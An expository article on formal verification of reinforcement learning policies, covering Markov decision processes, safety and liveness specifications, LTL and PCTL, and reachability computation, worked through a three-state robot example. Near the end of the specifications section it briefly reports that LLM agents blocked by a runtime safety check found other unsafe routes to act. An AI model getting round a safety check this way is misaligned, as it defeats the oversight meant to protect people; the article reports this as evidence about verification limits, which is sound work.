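# Theoretical foundations of reinforcement learning verification: Markov decision processes, reachability and safety specifications

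## Markov decision processes, policies and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a long series of decisions. At each step the program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a decision rule that collects a high total reward. Engineers have applied the method to robots, driving, games and medical treatment plans. In most recent systems the decision rule is a neural network, and an engineer can learn little from inspecting its weights about what the rule will do in a situation that did not occur in training.

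Verifying a reinforcement learning system means proving something about its behaviour over time before anyone relies on it, such as that a warehouse robot never drives into a person, or does so with a probability below a stated figure. The proof requires a precise model of the system. Most of this literature uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decision-making under uncertainty that came out of operations research in the 1950s.

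### The model

An MDP consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function P. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. Some actions may be unavailable in some states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) also label states, for example as "goal" or "crash", so that a requirement can refer to a whole set of states by name. In reinforcement learning, the definition also includes a reward function. Rewards are used to train a policy but are not needed for verification, as Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*.

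Each step has two parts, a choice of action and then a random draw of the next state. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, treat the choice as nondeterministic, meaning the model assigns it no probability. The choice can represent a controller's decision, the unknown behaviour of another system, or a detail the modeller left out.

"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not change the probabilities of what happens next. Whether this condition holds depends largely on what the modeller includes in the state. For example, if a robot's brakes weaken as its battery drains, its position alone is not a Markov state, but position and battery charge together may be.

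A robot with three states is enough to illustrate most of the theory. It begins in "start", where it has three actions, and it never leaves "goal" or "crash" after entering either one.

| Action in "start" | Stay in "start" | Move to "goal" | Move to "crash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| fast | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Policies, trajectories and the induced Markov chain

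A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state ("always slow") and stochastic if it picks from a distribution ("toss a coin between slow and fast"). As defined here, both kinds are memoryless, meaning that the choice depends only on the current state. Forejt and colleagues use a wider definition, in which the choice can depend on the whole history, as in "slow three times, then fast". The verification literature also calls policies strategies, schedulers or adversaries.

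Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. Under "always slow", one possible trajectory is start, slow, start, slow, goal. The robot stays once, with probability 0.8, and then arrives, with probability 0.2, so this trajectory has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under the coin-tossing policy, each choice of "slow" has probability 0.5, so the same trajectory has probability 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04.

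The slow robot also has a trajectory on which it stays in "start" forever. The probability that it is still there after 10 steps is 0.8 to the power 10, about 0.107. After 50 steps it is about 0.000014, and in the limit it is zero. The robot therefore reaches the goal almost surely, that is, with probability 1, even though not every trajectory reaches it. Anyone proving that this policy reaches the goal has to specify whether the claim is about every trajectory or about the probability.

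Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. The purely random process that is left is the induced Markov chain. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks a in s. For a memoryless policy the chain's transition probabilities are then

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

The coin-tossing robot stays in "start" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and crashes with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the same construction, which combines the randomness of the environment and the policy into one set of transition probabilities. A policy with memory also induces a chain, but its states are whole histories, of which there are infinitely many. Forejt and colleagues show that a finite chain suffices when the policy's memory is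 finite.

The policy can be a neural network. Gross describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, builds the induced chain. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to choose an action, adds the possible next states, and repeats this for each new state. The result is an ordinary Markov chain that can be checked without the network. The chain leaves out states that the policy can never reach, so a disastrous choice in one of them does not affect the verification result.

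### Value and discounting

Reinforcement learning compares policies by their value functions. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected sum of the rewards that follow:

v_π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the reward for the first step from s. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies. One reason to include it is that trajectories may never end. A reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity without discounting, and with γ = 0.9 it adds up to 10.

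The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which usually makes it easy to calculate. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9, then the value v of "start" under "always slow" satisfies v = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v, so v is about 0.714. The value is 0.9 under "always fast" and 0 under "always wait". A learner that maximises this value will go fast and crash one time in ten. The learner is working correctly, because the reward contains no term for crashing and discounting penalises delay.

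### Training, testing and verification

Training is a search for a policy with high value. It produces a policy and, at best, evidence that the policy earns a lot of reward.

Testing means running the policy and counting the outcomes, so it can miss rare failures. Ten runs of "always fast" all reach the goal with probability 0.9 to the power 10, about 0.35, so more than a third of ten-run tests would find nothing wrong with a policy that crashes a tenth of the time. Rarer failures require many more runs. Concluding with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one run in a thousand takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Testers can do better than random runs by deliberately searching for failures, which is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification as effective for finding bugs but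 weaker than verification, because a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. The two are still closely related, and a recent textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches falsification, the estimation of failure probabilities and formal reachability analysis within one framework.

Verification establishes a claim about all trajectories, or about their probability, by reasoning about the model. Storm calculates the probability on the whole induced chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation estimates it from a sample. If the calculated probability of reaching the goal is 0.82, the policy meets a requirement of at least 0.8 but not one of at least 0.9.

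Verifying a policy can reveal a failure even when scoring its decisions one at a time shows an improvement. In Gross's experiments, large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, without training, and then edited them to agree better with a dataset of optimal actions. In one of six runs with a fuel-reserve safety requirement, the edit raised agreement to 98.4% of the dataset's states but made the policy violate the requirement. The model checker Storm detected the violation, and the language model repaired it after one round of feedback from Storm.

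*Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines a verification method as sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if everything true has a proof. A sound method therefore never declares a violating policy correct. Suppose the true crash probability of "always fast" is 0.1, but a method can establish only that it lies between 0 and 0.15. The method can prove that the policy meets a limit of 0.2. The policy also meets a limit of 0.12, but the method cannot prove this and returns "unknown". It gives the same answer for a limit of 0.05, which the policy violates. Such a method is sound but incomplete. A method that declared the robot crash-free after ten runs without a crash would be unsound.

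A method that always returns "unknown" is still sound, so a sound method's usefulness depends on how often it reaches a verdict. Landers and Doryab note that complete verification, which always reaches a verdict, is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Why the environment belongs in the claim

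Verifying a policy has to cover its environment as well as its network, because small risks accumulate over repeated decisions. If a policy has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step, given that it has not failed before, its chance of failing within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.632. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Keeping the total chance of failure below 0.01 would require a chance of about 0.00001 per step.

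Even this sum assumes that the risk is the same at every step, but it usually is not. A slightly bad turn can leave a robot closer to a wall, where the next turn is riskier. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give this as their main reason why guarantees for ordinary neural networks do not carry over to policies. An image classifier receives its inputs from outside, whereas a policy helps determine which states it meets next. A policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe as errors add up.

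Whether a policy is safe also depends on the MDP, so a safety claim must specify the MDP it applies to. For example, if better brakes cut the crash probability of the action "fast" from 0.1 to 0.01, the unchanged policy "always fast" goes from violating a limit of 0.05 to meeting it.

### Three research traditions

Probabilistic model checking is the tradition closest to the definitions above. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct and found this especially hard for programs running in parallel. Users write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. A tool such as PRISM, Storm or Modest then builds the states and solves a system of equations over them. The field later expanded to communication protocols, security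 and biology, and more recently to robotics, where the aim is more often to compute a policy that meets a specification than to check a finished one. The number of states is a persistent difficulty. A full model of Orchard, the children's board game that Volk and colleagues use as their example, already has around 22,500. Regular structure makes much larger models feasible, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10¹⁰ states each. If a learned policy reads real-valued sensors, there is no finite list of states for a tool to build.

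Control theory starts from that continuous case. The state is a vector of real numbers, such as position and speed, and equations of motion describe how it changes. Uncertainty is often modeled as a bounded disturbance, such as wind up to a certain strength, without probabilities, and the engineer analyzes the worst case. Manganaris and colleagues cover several methods. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which a system can or cannot be kept safe. Set propagation computes how a whole set of possible states evolves over time. Certificates, including Lyapunov and barrier functions, are functions of the state that must satisfy certain one-step conditions. Checking those conditions proves a property of whole trajectories.

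Neural network analysis is the youngest of the three and began with networks in general. In its basic form, it is used to check whether a single call of the network maps every input in a given set to an output in an allowed set. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with a laser range sensor and an obstacle straight ahead. The property to prove is that "forward" never gets the highest score for any reading within a small margin of the nominal one. Some methods use a constraint solver to search for an input that violates the property. Others compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. Neither calculation includes a transition function.

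### Verification as reachability

Despite these differences, the methods arguably all address whether a trajectory in an MDP can enter a given set of states and, if so, how likely it is to do so. This is almost literally true of model checking, since "the robot crashes with probability at most 0.05" is a statement about reaching the state "crash". Control theory replaces the random draw with the worst disturbance, so the question becomes whether the unsafe set can be reached at all. Neural network analysis gives only part of the answer, because it determines which actions the policy might take from a given set of states, and this result must still be combined with a model of the environment. The connection between the methods is more than a matter of vocabulary because it rests on a recursion like the one for value, in which what can happen from a state depends on what can happen from the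 states one step later.

The claim is easy to overstate. An equation that holds exactly for three states and known probabilities may give only a bound when the states are continuous, and may not be useful when the probabilities are guesses. How much of it still holds has to be checked for each method.

Marzari and colleagues sort the field differently, by the kind of guarantee each method gives. Their first axis, the paradigm, separates formal methods, which are designed to give a definite verdict, from probabilistic ones, which estimate or bound the likelihood of a violation. The temporal scope is either step-wise (one decision of the policy) or multi-step (the policy and its environment over time). The strength of the guarantee ranges from "sound and complete" through "sound" to "probabilistic". They also record whether a method works directly on trained policies or needs substantial reformulation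 first. They treat separately the methods that map out every state in which a policy picks an unsafe action.

Marzari and colleagues label only three of the methods in their overview as multi-step. One checks learned Lyapunov functions, another monitors a barrier function while the system runs, and the third bounds the probability of meeting a temporal-logic requirement. All the other methods analyze a single decision. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise analysis the most mature part of the field, and most of the tools they list come from neural network verification. The best-developed tools therefore don't show how small risks compound over many decisions.

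The survey's term "probabilistic" covers two kinds of result. A method may report, with some stated confidence, that a policy is probably safe, or it may prove, with no statistical doubt, that the probability of a crash is 0.1. Storm does the latter, up to numerical error, and the result is a formal proof about a random process. Whether a claim mentions a probability is separate from whether the evidence for it is statistical, so an exact calculation on an induced Markov chain doesn't fit comfortably in either half of the survey's first axis.

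## Safety specifications: requirements on what may happen over time

A full specification needs a set of trajectories and a limit on the probability of that set. In the claim that a robot crashes with probability at most 0.05, the set contains every trajectory with a crash, and the limit is 0.05. The choice of set determines what evidence can settle the claim and which methods can prove it.

### Safety and liveness

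Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as the set of acceptable infinite sequences of states. A run that ends becomes infinite by repeating its last state, as the robot's run does when it reaches "goal" or "crash".

P is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no continuation can repair:

if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite sequence β,

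where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. "Never crash" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a crash can make the trajectory crash-free. The verification literature calls such a prefix a bad prefix.

P is a liveness property if no finite prefix can refute it:

for every finite sequence α there is an infinite sequence β with αβ ∈ P.

"Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property because no finite prefix of a sequence of states can refute it. A robot that has stayed in "start" for a million steps may still reach the goal on the next one. Liveness is defined over all sequences of states, including those the MDP makes impossible, so even a prefix that ends in "crash" does not refute the property, although the robot may be unable to reach the goal from there.

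These definitions differ from the everyday sense of "safety". "Reach the goal within 10 steps" is a safety property, although it sounds like a demand for progress, because ten steps without reaching the goal violate it permanently. "The emergency brake eventually engages" is a liveness property, even though most people would call it a safety requirement.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) call a property a guarantee property, or co-safety property, if a finite prefix confirms it whenever it holds. The liveness property "eventually reach the goal" is also a guarantee property, because reaching the goal once confirms it. No finite prefix can confirm or refute "every request is eventually acknowledged". After any prefix, the next request may go unanswered forever, or every request may be acknowledged, so a monitor watching the running system could never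 return a verdict.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let C be the set of all sequences that have no bad prefix for P. C is the smallest safety property that contains P, but it may also contain sequences outside P. Let L be the set of all sequences except those extras, so that P is the intersection of C and L. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix had none, all its continuations would be in C but outside P. The prefix would then be a bad prefix for P, so its continuations could not be in C, which is a contradiction. Amjad and colleagues proved the theorem in a different way in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

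Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. Proving safety involves showing that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Proving liveness requires a measure of the remaining distance that cannot keep shrinking forever.

### Invariants, reachability and reach-avoid

The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that each state must satisfy on its own, such as "not in crash". Other safety properties depend on history. For example, checking that a warning comes before any shutdown requires knowing whether a warning has already occurred, which the current state may not record.

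Reachability requires the trajectory to enter a target set. It is a liveness property unless it has a deadline, which makes it a safety property. Avoiding a set is the negation of reaching it, so a method that calculates the probability of reaching a crash state also gives the probability of never crashing.

Reach-avoid combines the two by requiring the system to reach the goal without crashing first. It is neither a liveness property, because a crash before the goal violates it permanently, nor a safety property, because a robot that waits forever violates it without ever producing a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider split it into a safety part, "no crash before the goal", and a liveness part, "the goal eventually". Control engineers often encode the same sets with a margin function, whose sign shows whether a state is inside or outside the set.

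Reinforcement learning commonly uses a different kind of requirement, a limit on expected cost, which constrains the average cost over trajectories without classifying each one as acceptable or unacceptable.

### Two temporal logics

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas follow the grammar

ψ ::= true | a | ψ ∧ ψ | ¬ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ,

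where a is a label such as "goal". A label is true of a sequence if the sequence's first state carries it. X ψ ("next") is true if ψ is true from the next state onwards. ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until") is true if ψ₂ becomes true now or later and ψ₁ is true at every position before that. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: F ψ ("eventually") stands for true U ψ, and G ψ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬ψ. A deadline is a nest of X operators, so that F≤2 goal means goal ∨ X(goal ∨ X goal).

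| Requirement | LTL formula | Class | What a finite prefix can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crash | G ¬crash | safety | refute it |
| Reach the goal within 10 steps | F≤10 goal | safety | refute or confirm it |
| Reach the goal eventually | F goal | liveness | confirm it |
| Reach the goal without crashing first | ¬crash U goal | neither | refute or confirm it, though waiting forever does neither |
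| Eventually stay in the goal for good | F G goal | liveness | neither |

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trajectory and contains no probabilities. A probabilistic requirement sets a bound on the probability that the whole formula holds. For example, P≥0.95[G ¬crash] requires the probability of never crashing to be at least 0.95.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has the bound inside the grammar. A PCTL formula φ is true or false of a state:

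φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p[X φ] | P⋈p[φ U φ] | P⋈p[φ U≤k φ],

where ⋈ is one of ≤, <, ≥ and >. The robot's crash limit is P≤0.05[F crash]. It is true of "start" if the trajectories from "start" that ever enter "crash" have a total probability of at most 0.05. In Forejt and colleagues' definition, a formula about an MDP must hold under every policy. The robot's MDP therefore fails this one, because "always fast" crashes with probability 0.1. The induced chain of "always slow" meets it. The coin-tossing policy does not, even though its crash probability at each step is exactly 0.05. It leaves "start" with probability 0.6 per step, of which 0.05 leads to a crash, so it eventually crashes with probability 0.05/0.6, or 1/12.

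The robot's main requirements look much the same in both logics:

| Requirement | PCTL | LTL with a probability bound |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with probability at most 0.05 | P≤0.05[F crash] | P≥0.95[G ¬crash] |
| Reach the goal without crashing, with probability at least 0.9 | P≥0.9[¬crash U goal] | P≥0.9[¬crash U goal] |
| Reach the goal within 10 steps, with probability at least 0.85 | P≥0.85[F≤10 goal] | P≥0.85[F≤10 goal] |
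| Settle in the goal and never crash, with joint probability at least 0.9 | no direct form | P≥0.9[F G goal ∧ G ¬crash] |

PCTL cannot directly express the requirement in the last row because each P may contain only one temporal operator. It does allow one P inside another, so it can state requirements about future probabilities. Forejt and colleagues give the example of requiring that a system that has stopped working almost surely reaches a state from which it has more than a 0.99 chance of working for the next 100 time units. They warn that nested formulas can be subtle, since each P ranges over all policies separately.

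Adding a probability also changes what counts as finite evidence. In *Probably Safe or Live*, Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) replace the single trajectory with the tree of all possible futures, and the finite prefix with the tree cut off at some depth. "Crash with probability at most 0.05" is then a safety property. If the true probability is higher, the probability of crashing within some finite number of steps also exceeds 0.05, and a tool can list those crashes as a counterexample. If the requirement says "less than" instead of "at most", there may be no finite counterexample. The coin-tossing robot violates "crash with probability less than 1/12", but its probability of crashing within any finite number of steps is below 1/12, so no finite part of the tree reveals the violation. "Reach the goal with probability at least 0.9" is a liveness property, because any cut-off tree has a continuation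 that meets it.

### Four strengths of claim

"The policy reaches the goal" can mean at least four things: that it does so on every trajectory, almost surely, with probability at least p, or within a step limit. The robot's three simplest policies differ in which of these requirements they satisfy.

| Policy | On every trajectory | Almost surely | With probability at least 0.9 | Within 10 steps, with probability at least 0.9 |
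|---|---|---|---|---|
| always slow | no | yes | yes | no (0.893) |
| always fast | no | no (0.9) | yes | yes |
| always wait | no | no | no | no |

Under "always slow", every trajectory reaches the goal except the one that stays in "start" forever, which has probability zero. The PCTL formula P≥1[F goal] expresses only the almost-sure claim, that the goal is reached with probability 1. The stronger claim, that every trajectory reaches the goal, has no probability bound and requires the LTL formula F goal to hold on every trajectory.

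A claim that holds on every trajectory also holds almost surely, and a claim that holds almost surely also holds with probability at least p. A step limit isn't part of this ranking because it changes the event and can be combined with any of the three. This is why "always slow" does better than "always fast" on almost-sure arrival but worse on arrival within 10 steps. Almost-sure arrival doesn't limit how long the robot takes. If "slow" succeeded with probability 0.001 per step, the robot would still arrive almost surely, after an average of 1,000 steps.

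For safety properties of a finite MDP, "almost surely" and "on every trajectory" are equivalent. Every violation has a bad prefix, which has positive probability because it consists of finitely many steps that each have positive probability. So if a policy crashes with probability zero, none of its trajectories crashes. The two claims can differ only for requirements such as F goal, which a trajectory can violate without ever producing a bad prefix. The argument fails in continuous state spaces, where an exact sequence of positions can have probability zero and still be possible.

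### From a formula to a reachability problem

Many other long-run objectives, including LTL formulas and average reward, reduce to variants of reachability, so a tool does not need a separate algorithm for every formula. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) singles out reachability for this reason.

The reduction is easiest to follow for a safety property. Forejt and colleagues consider a system that detects a fault and must issue a warning before it shuts down. With probability 0.8 it warns and then shuts down, and with probability 0.2 it shuts down at once. They describe the bad prefixes with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a sequence of symbols. The automaton enters an error state if "shutdown" comes before "warn". When the automaton runs alongside the system, the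 requirement becomes that the combined system never reaches an error state. It reaches an error state with probability 0.2, so the requirement holds with probability 0.8.

Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, so the automaton has to judge infinite sequences. A common choice is a deterministic Rabin automaton. It comes with one or more pairs (L, K) of sets of automaton states, and it accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, its run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. The reduction then takes four steps:

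1. Translate the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it.
2. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. An action changes s with the MDP's own probabilities, and the automaton's fixed rule then updates q.
3. Find the accepting end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the process can stay forever and move from any state to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from K and none from L.
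4. Compute the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. This equals the maximum probability of satisfying the formula.

The last step works because, under any policy, a trajectory almost surely ends up in some end component. Once it is in an accepting one, a policy can keep it there and visit every state in it infinitely often. To find the minimum probability of a formula, one computes the maximum probability of its negation and subtracts it from 1. If the policy is fixed, the product is a Markov chain, and one looks instead for sets of states that the chain never leaves and within which it can get from any state to any other. Katoen treats the chain case this way in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*.

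The formula F≤2 goal means "reach the goal within two steps". An automaton for it has four states: "2 left", "1 left", "done" and "late". Each step moves the automaton to "done" if the robot has arrived in time, and otherwise from "2 left" to "1 left" or from "1 left" to "late". It never leaves "done" or "late", and it accepts a run that visits "done" infinitely often. The product begins in (start, 2 left) and has seven reachable states. The robot can remain forever in four of them: (goal, done), which is accepting, and (goal, late), (crash, late) and, by waiting, (start, late), which are not.

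With one step left, the best action is "fast", which succeeds with probability 0.9. With two steps left, "fast" again gives 0.9, but "slow" gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, because a robot that stays in "start" can still go fast. The best policy therefore goes slow first and then fast, for a maximum probability of 0.92. This policy needs memory because it takes different actions in the same MDP state. The best memoryless policy, even if it chooses randomly, reaches only about 0.9002. In the product, "start" appears once with two steps left and once with one, so a memoryless policy is enough because the automaton state serves as the memory.

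Finding the end components takes more care for a formula about the long run. In another example from Forejt and colleagues, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or by a risky one, which succeeds or fails with equal probability. After a failure the system can reset. The formula requires the system to finish for good and to have tried the risky procedure at least once. The product contains two copies of the finished state, one for runs that included a risky attempt and one for runs that did not, and only the first lies in an accepting end component. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is 1, which the system achieves by choosing the risky procedure every time and resetting after every failure.

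The automaton must not depend on guesses about the future. A nondeterministic automaton may accept a sequence only if it guesses correctly what comes next, and Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) note in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a policy cannot make such guesses optimally without seeing future events. Büchi automata have a simpler acceptance rule, requiring only that the run visit some set of states infinitely often, but deterministic ones cannot express F G goal. Hahn and colleagues compromise on an automaton that may guess once and is deterministic from then on, and they use it to build rewards for a learner.

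In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, that is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. The product can have as many states as the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states. Common requirements need far smaller automata, and reach-avoid needs only three states: undecided, succeeded and failed. Deadlines can also make the automaton large. The automaton for F≤k goal has k + 2 states, so a seven-digit deadline means at least a million. PCTL avoids the doubly exponential growth. According to Forejt and colleagues, the time to check a PCTL formula grows polynomially with the model and linearly with the formula's length, although it also grows in proportion to the value of a deadline k.

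The reduction is exact for a finite MDP with known probabilities. Several learning methods train a policy directly on the product, but the trained policy must still be checked. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods may guarantee that the optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, but training may not produce an optimal policy. Outside finite state and action spaces, the trained policy usually has no guarantee.

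### When the specification is wrong

Even a sound method can prove only that a policy satisfies the specified formula, which may not express what the engineer meant.

The labels can be wrong, and no step of the reduction checks them. Suppose the 0.1 crash probability of "fast" is made up of a 0.02 probability of hard collisions and a 0.08 probability of scrapes, and the modeller labels only the collisions as "crash". The formula and the arithmetic are still correct, but "always fast" passes the limit P≤0.05[F crash] because its calculated crash probability is 0.02.

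A hazard can also be missing from the model. If the state records the robot's position but not the positions of people around it, no formula over those states can express a collision with a person. Adding people's positions multiplies the number of states, so modellers have a practical reason to leave hazards out.

A policy can satisfy some rules by doing nothing. "Always wait" satisfies G ¬crash on every trajectory, the strongest form of the claim. This weakness follows from the definition of safety because, as Alpern and Schneider observe, a safety property can never require that something eventually happens. Some liveness properties have a similar weakness. A system that never receives a request satisfies "every request is eventually acknowledged". For the robot, the reach-avoid requirement P≥0.9[¬crash U goal] rules out "always wait", which satisfies the inner formula with probability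 0. The engineer must then choose the threshold and any deadline carefully. Raising the threshold to 0.95 rules out "always fast", while keeping it at 0.9 and adding a five-step deadline rules out "always slow", which arrives in time with probability only 0.67.

There is little evidence on how often specifications are wrong in practice, and the clearest figures concern agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Such translations usually have valid syntax, so a checker would process a wrong one normally and check the system against the wrong requirement. In another study, a runtime check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed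 fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A filter on single actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely, which is a reach-avoid requirement. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as very low. The figures also come from planning text and transactional software tools, so they are weak evidence about the error rate for robot controllers.

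The objection limits what a proof establishes, but the proof is still useful. A formula such as P≤0.05[F crash], together with a definition of "crash", is short enough for other people to read and dispute, unlike a network's weights. Engineers can also test a specification on policies they already understand. For example, if a policy that always waits satisfies the specification, the specification lacks a requirement to make progress.

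## The probability of reaching a bad state, and how it is computed

For a finite MDP, the automaton construction reduces checking a specification to computing the maximum or minimum probability of ever reaching a set of target states. When the target states are bad, such as "crash", verification usually uses the maximum over all policies, because if that maximum is within a limit, the probability under every policy is too.

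### A recursion for the probability

Let x(s) be the maximum probability of reaching the target T from state s. If s is already in T, then x(s) = 1. Otherwise the robot takes some action a and lands in s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). Because the process is Markov, the maximum probability from there is x(s′). Averaging over the next states gives a value for each action, and the largest of these is the value of the state:

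x(s) = 1 if s is in T, and otherwise x(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

The minimum probability satisfies the same equation with min in place of max. If a policy fixes every choice, only the sum remains, so the equations are linear.

Evaluating the right-hand side at any guess x, which assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, gives a new guess, B(x). The map B is the Bellman operator for reachability. The true probabilities are a fixed point of B, so they satisfy B(x) = x, but B may have other fixed points.

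For the robot, let the target be "crash", so x(crash) = 1. The robot never leaves "goal", so the equation there is x(goal) = x(goal), which is true of any number. A search of the transition graph settles the matter, because no path leads from "goal" to "crash" and x(goal) must therefore be 0. PRISM runs searches of this kind, for states with probability 0 or 1, before it does any arithmetic. The equation for "start" then has one term each for slow, fast and wait:

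x(start) = max{0.8 · x(start), 0.1, x(start)}.

The right-hand side equals x(start) whenever x(start) is at least 0.1. Every number from 0.1 to 1 is therefore a fixed point, and the equation alone doesn't determine the crash probability.

### Why the least solution is the right one

The true answer is 0.1. Only "fast" can cause a crash, and the robot can go fast only once because that action always takes it out of "start". The true answer is the smallest fixed point, both here and in general.

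We can see why by starting with the guess x₀, which is 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, and applying B repeatedly. After k applications, xₖ(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the target from s within k steps. These probabilities never decrease as k grows. Their limit is the maximum probability of ever reaching the target, because any trajectory that reaches it does so after a finite number of steps.

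Now let y be any fixed point. It is at least as large as x₀ in every state. B is monotone, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs, so B(y) is at least B(x₀). Since B(y) = y and B(x₀) = x₁, y is at least x₁. Repeating the step shows that y is at least x₂, x₃ and so on, and hence at least their limit, which is the true probabilities. These are themselves a fixed point, so they are the least one. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) bases its method for checking a model checker's results on this fact, which also holds for minimum probabilities.

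### End components and how to collapse them

The false solutions come from the action "wait", which on its own gives the equation x(start) = x(start), which any value satisfies. The state "start" with the action "wait" is an end component, since the robot can stay there forever. Brázdil and colleagues credit two independent lines of work, one of them an earlier version of their own, with identifying end components as the only obstacle to convergence from above.

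An end component can contain several states. Suppose a robot can pass freely between rooms A and B. Leaving the building from A leads to a crash with probability 0.3, and leaving from B with probability 0.6. The equations are

x(A) = max{x(B), 0.3} and x(B) = max{x(A), 0.6}.

Any common value from 0.6 to 1 solves both equations. If rooms A and B both have the value 0.8, for example, each value is justified only by the other.

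*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes the standard remedy, which is to collapse each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. The two rooms become one state with two exits, and x = max{0.3, 0.6} = 0.6 is the only solution. This doesn't change the maximum probability, because a robot in either room can first walk to either exit. In the three-state example, collapsing only deletes "wait". The equation becomes x(start) = max{0.8 · x(start), 0.1}, whose only solution is 0.1.

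Minimum probabilities must be computed differently, because staying in an end component forever may be the best way to avoid the target. For example, the minimum probability of reaching the goal is 0, since the robot can always wait. But every number from 0 to 0.9 satisfies the equation for this probability, x = min{0.2 + 0.8x, 0.9, x}. Deleting "wait" would give the wrong answer, 0.9. The correct method is to use a graph search again to find all the states from which some policy has no chance of reaching the target, and set their values to 0. Chatterjee and colleagues use the known result that this leaves exactly one fixed point.

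### Linear programming

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. In a comparison of algorithms published in March 2026, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, give this one for the maximum probability:

minimise Σ_s x(s), subject to
- 0 ≤ x(s) ≤ 1 for every state,
- x(s) = 1 for every s in T,
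- x(s) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state s and every action a available there.

The inequalities require x(s) to be at least the value of each action, and the minimisation finds the smallest x(s) that satisfies them. For the robot they are x ≥ 0.8x, x ≥ 0.1 and x ≥ x. The last is always true, so it has no effect, and the minimum is 0.1. For minimum probabilities, the program maximises and the inequalities are reversed, so the states with probability 0 have to be set to 0 beforehand. Otherwise the program would again give 0.9 as the minimum probability of reaching the goal.

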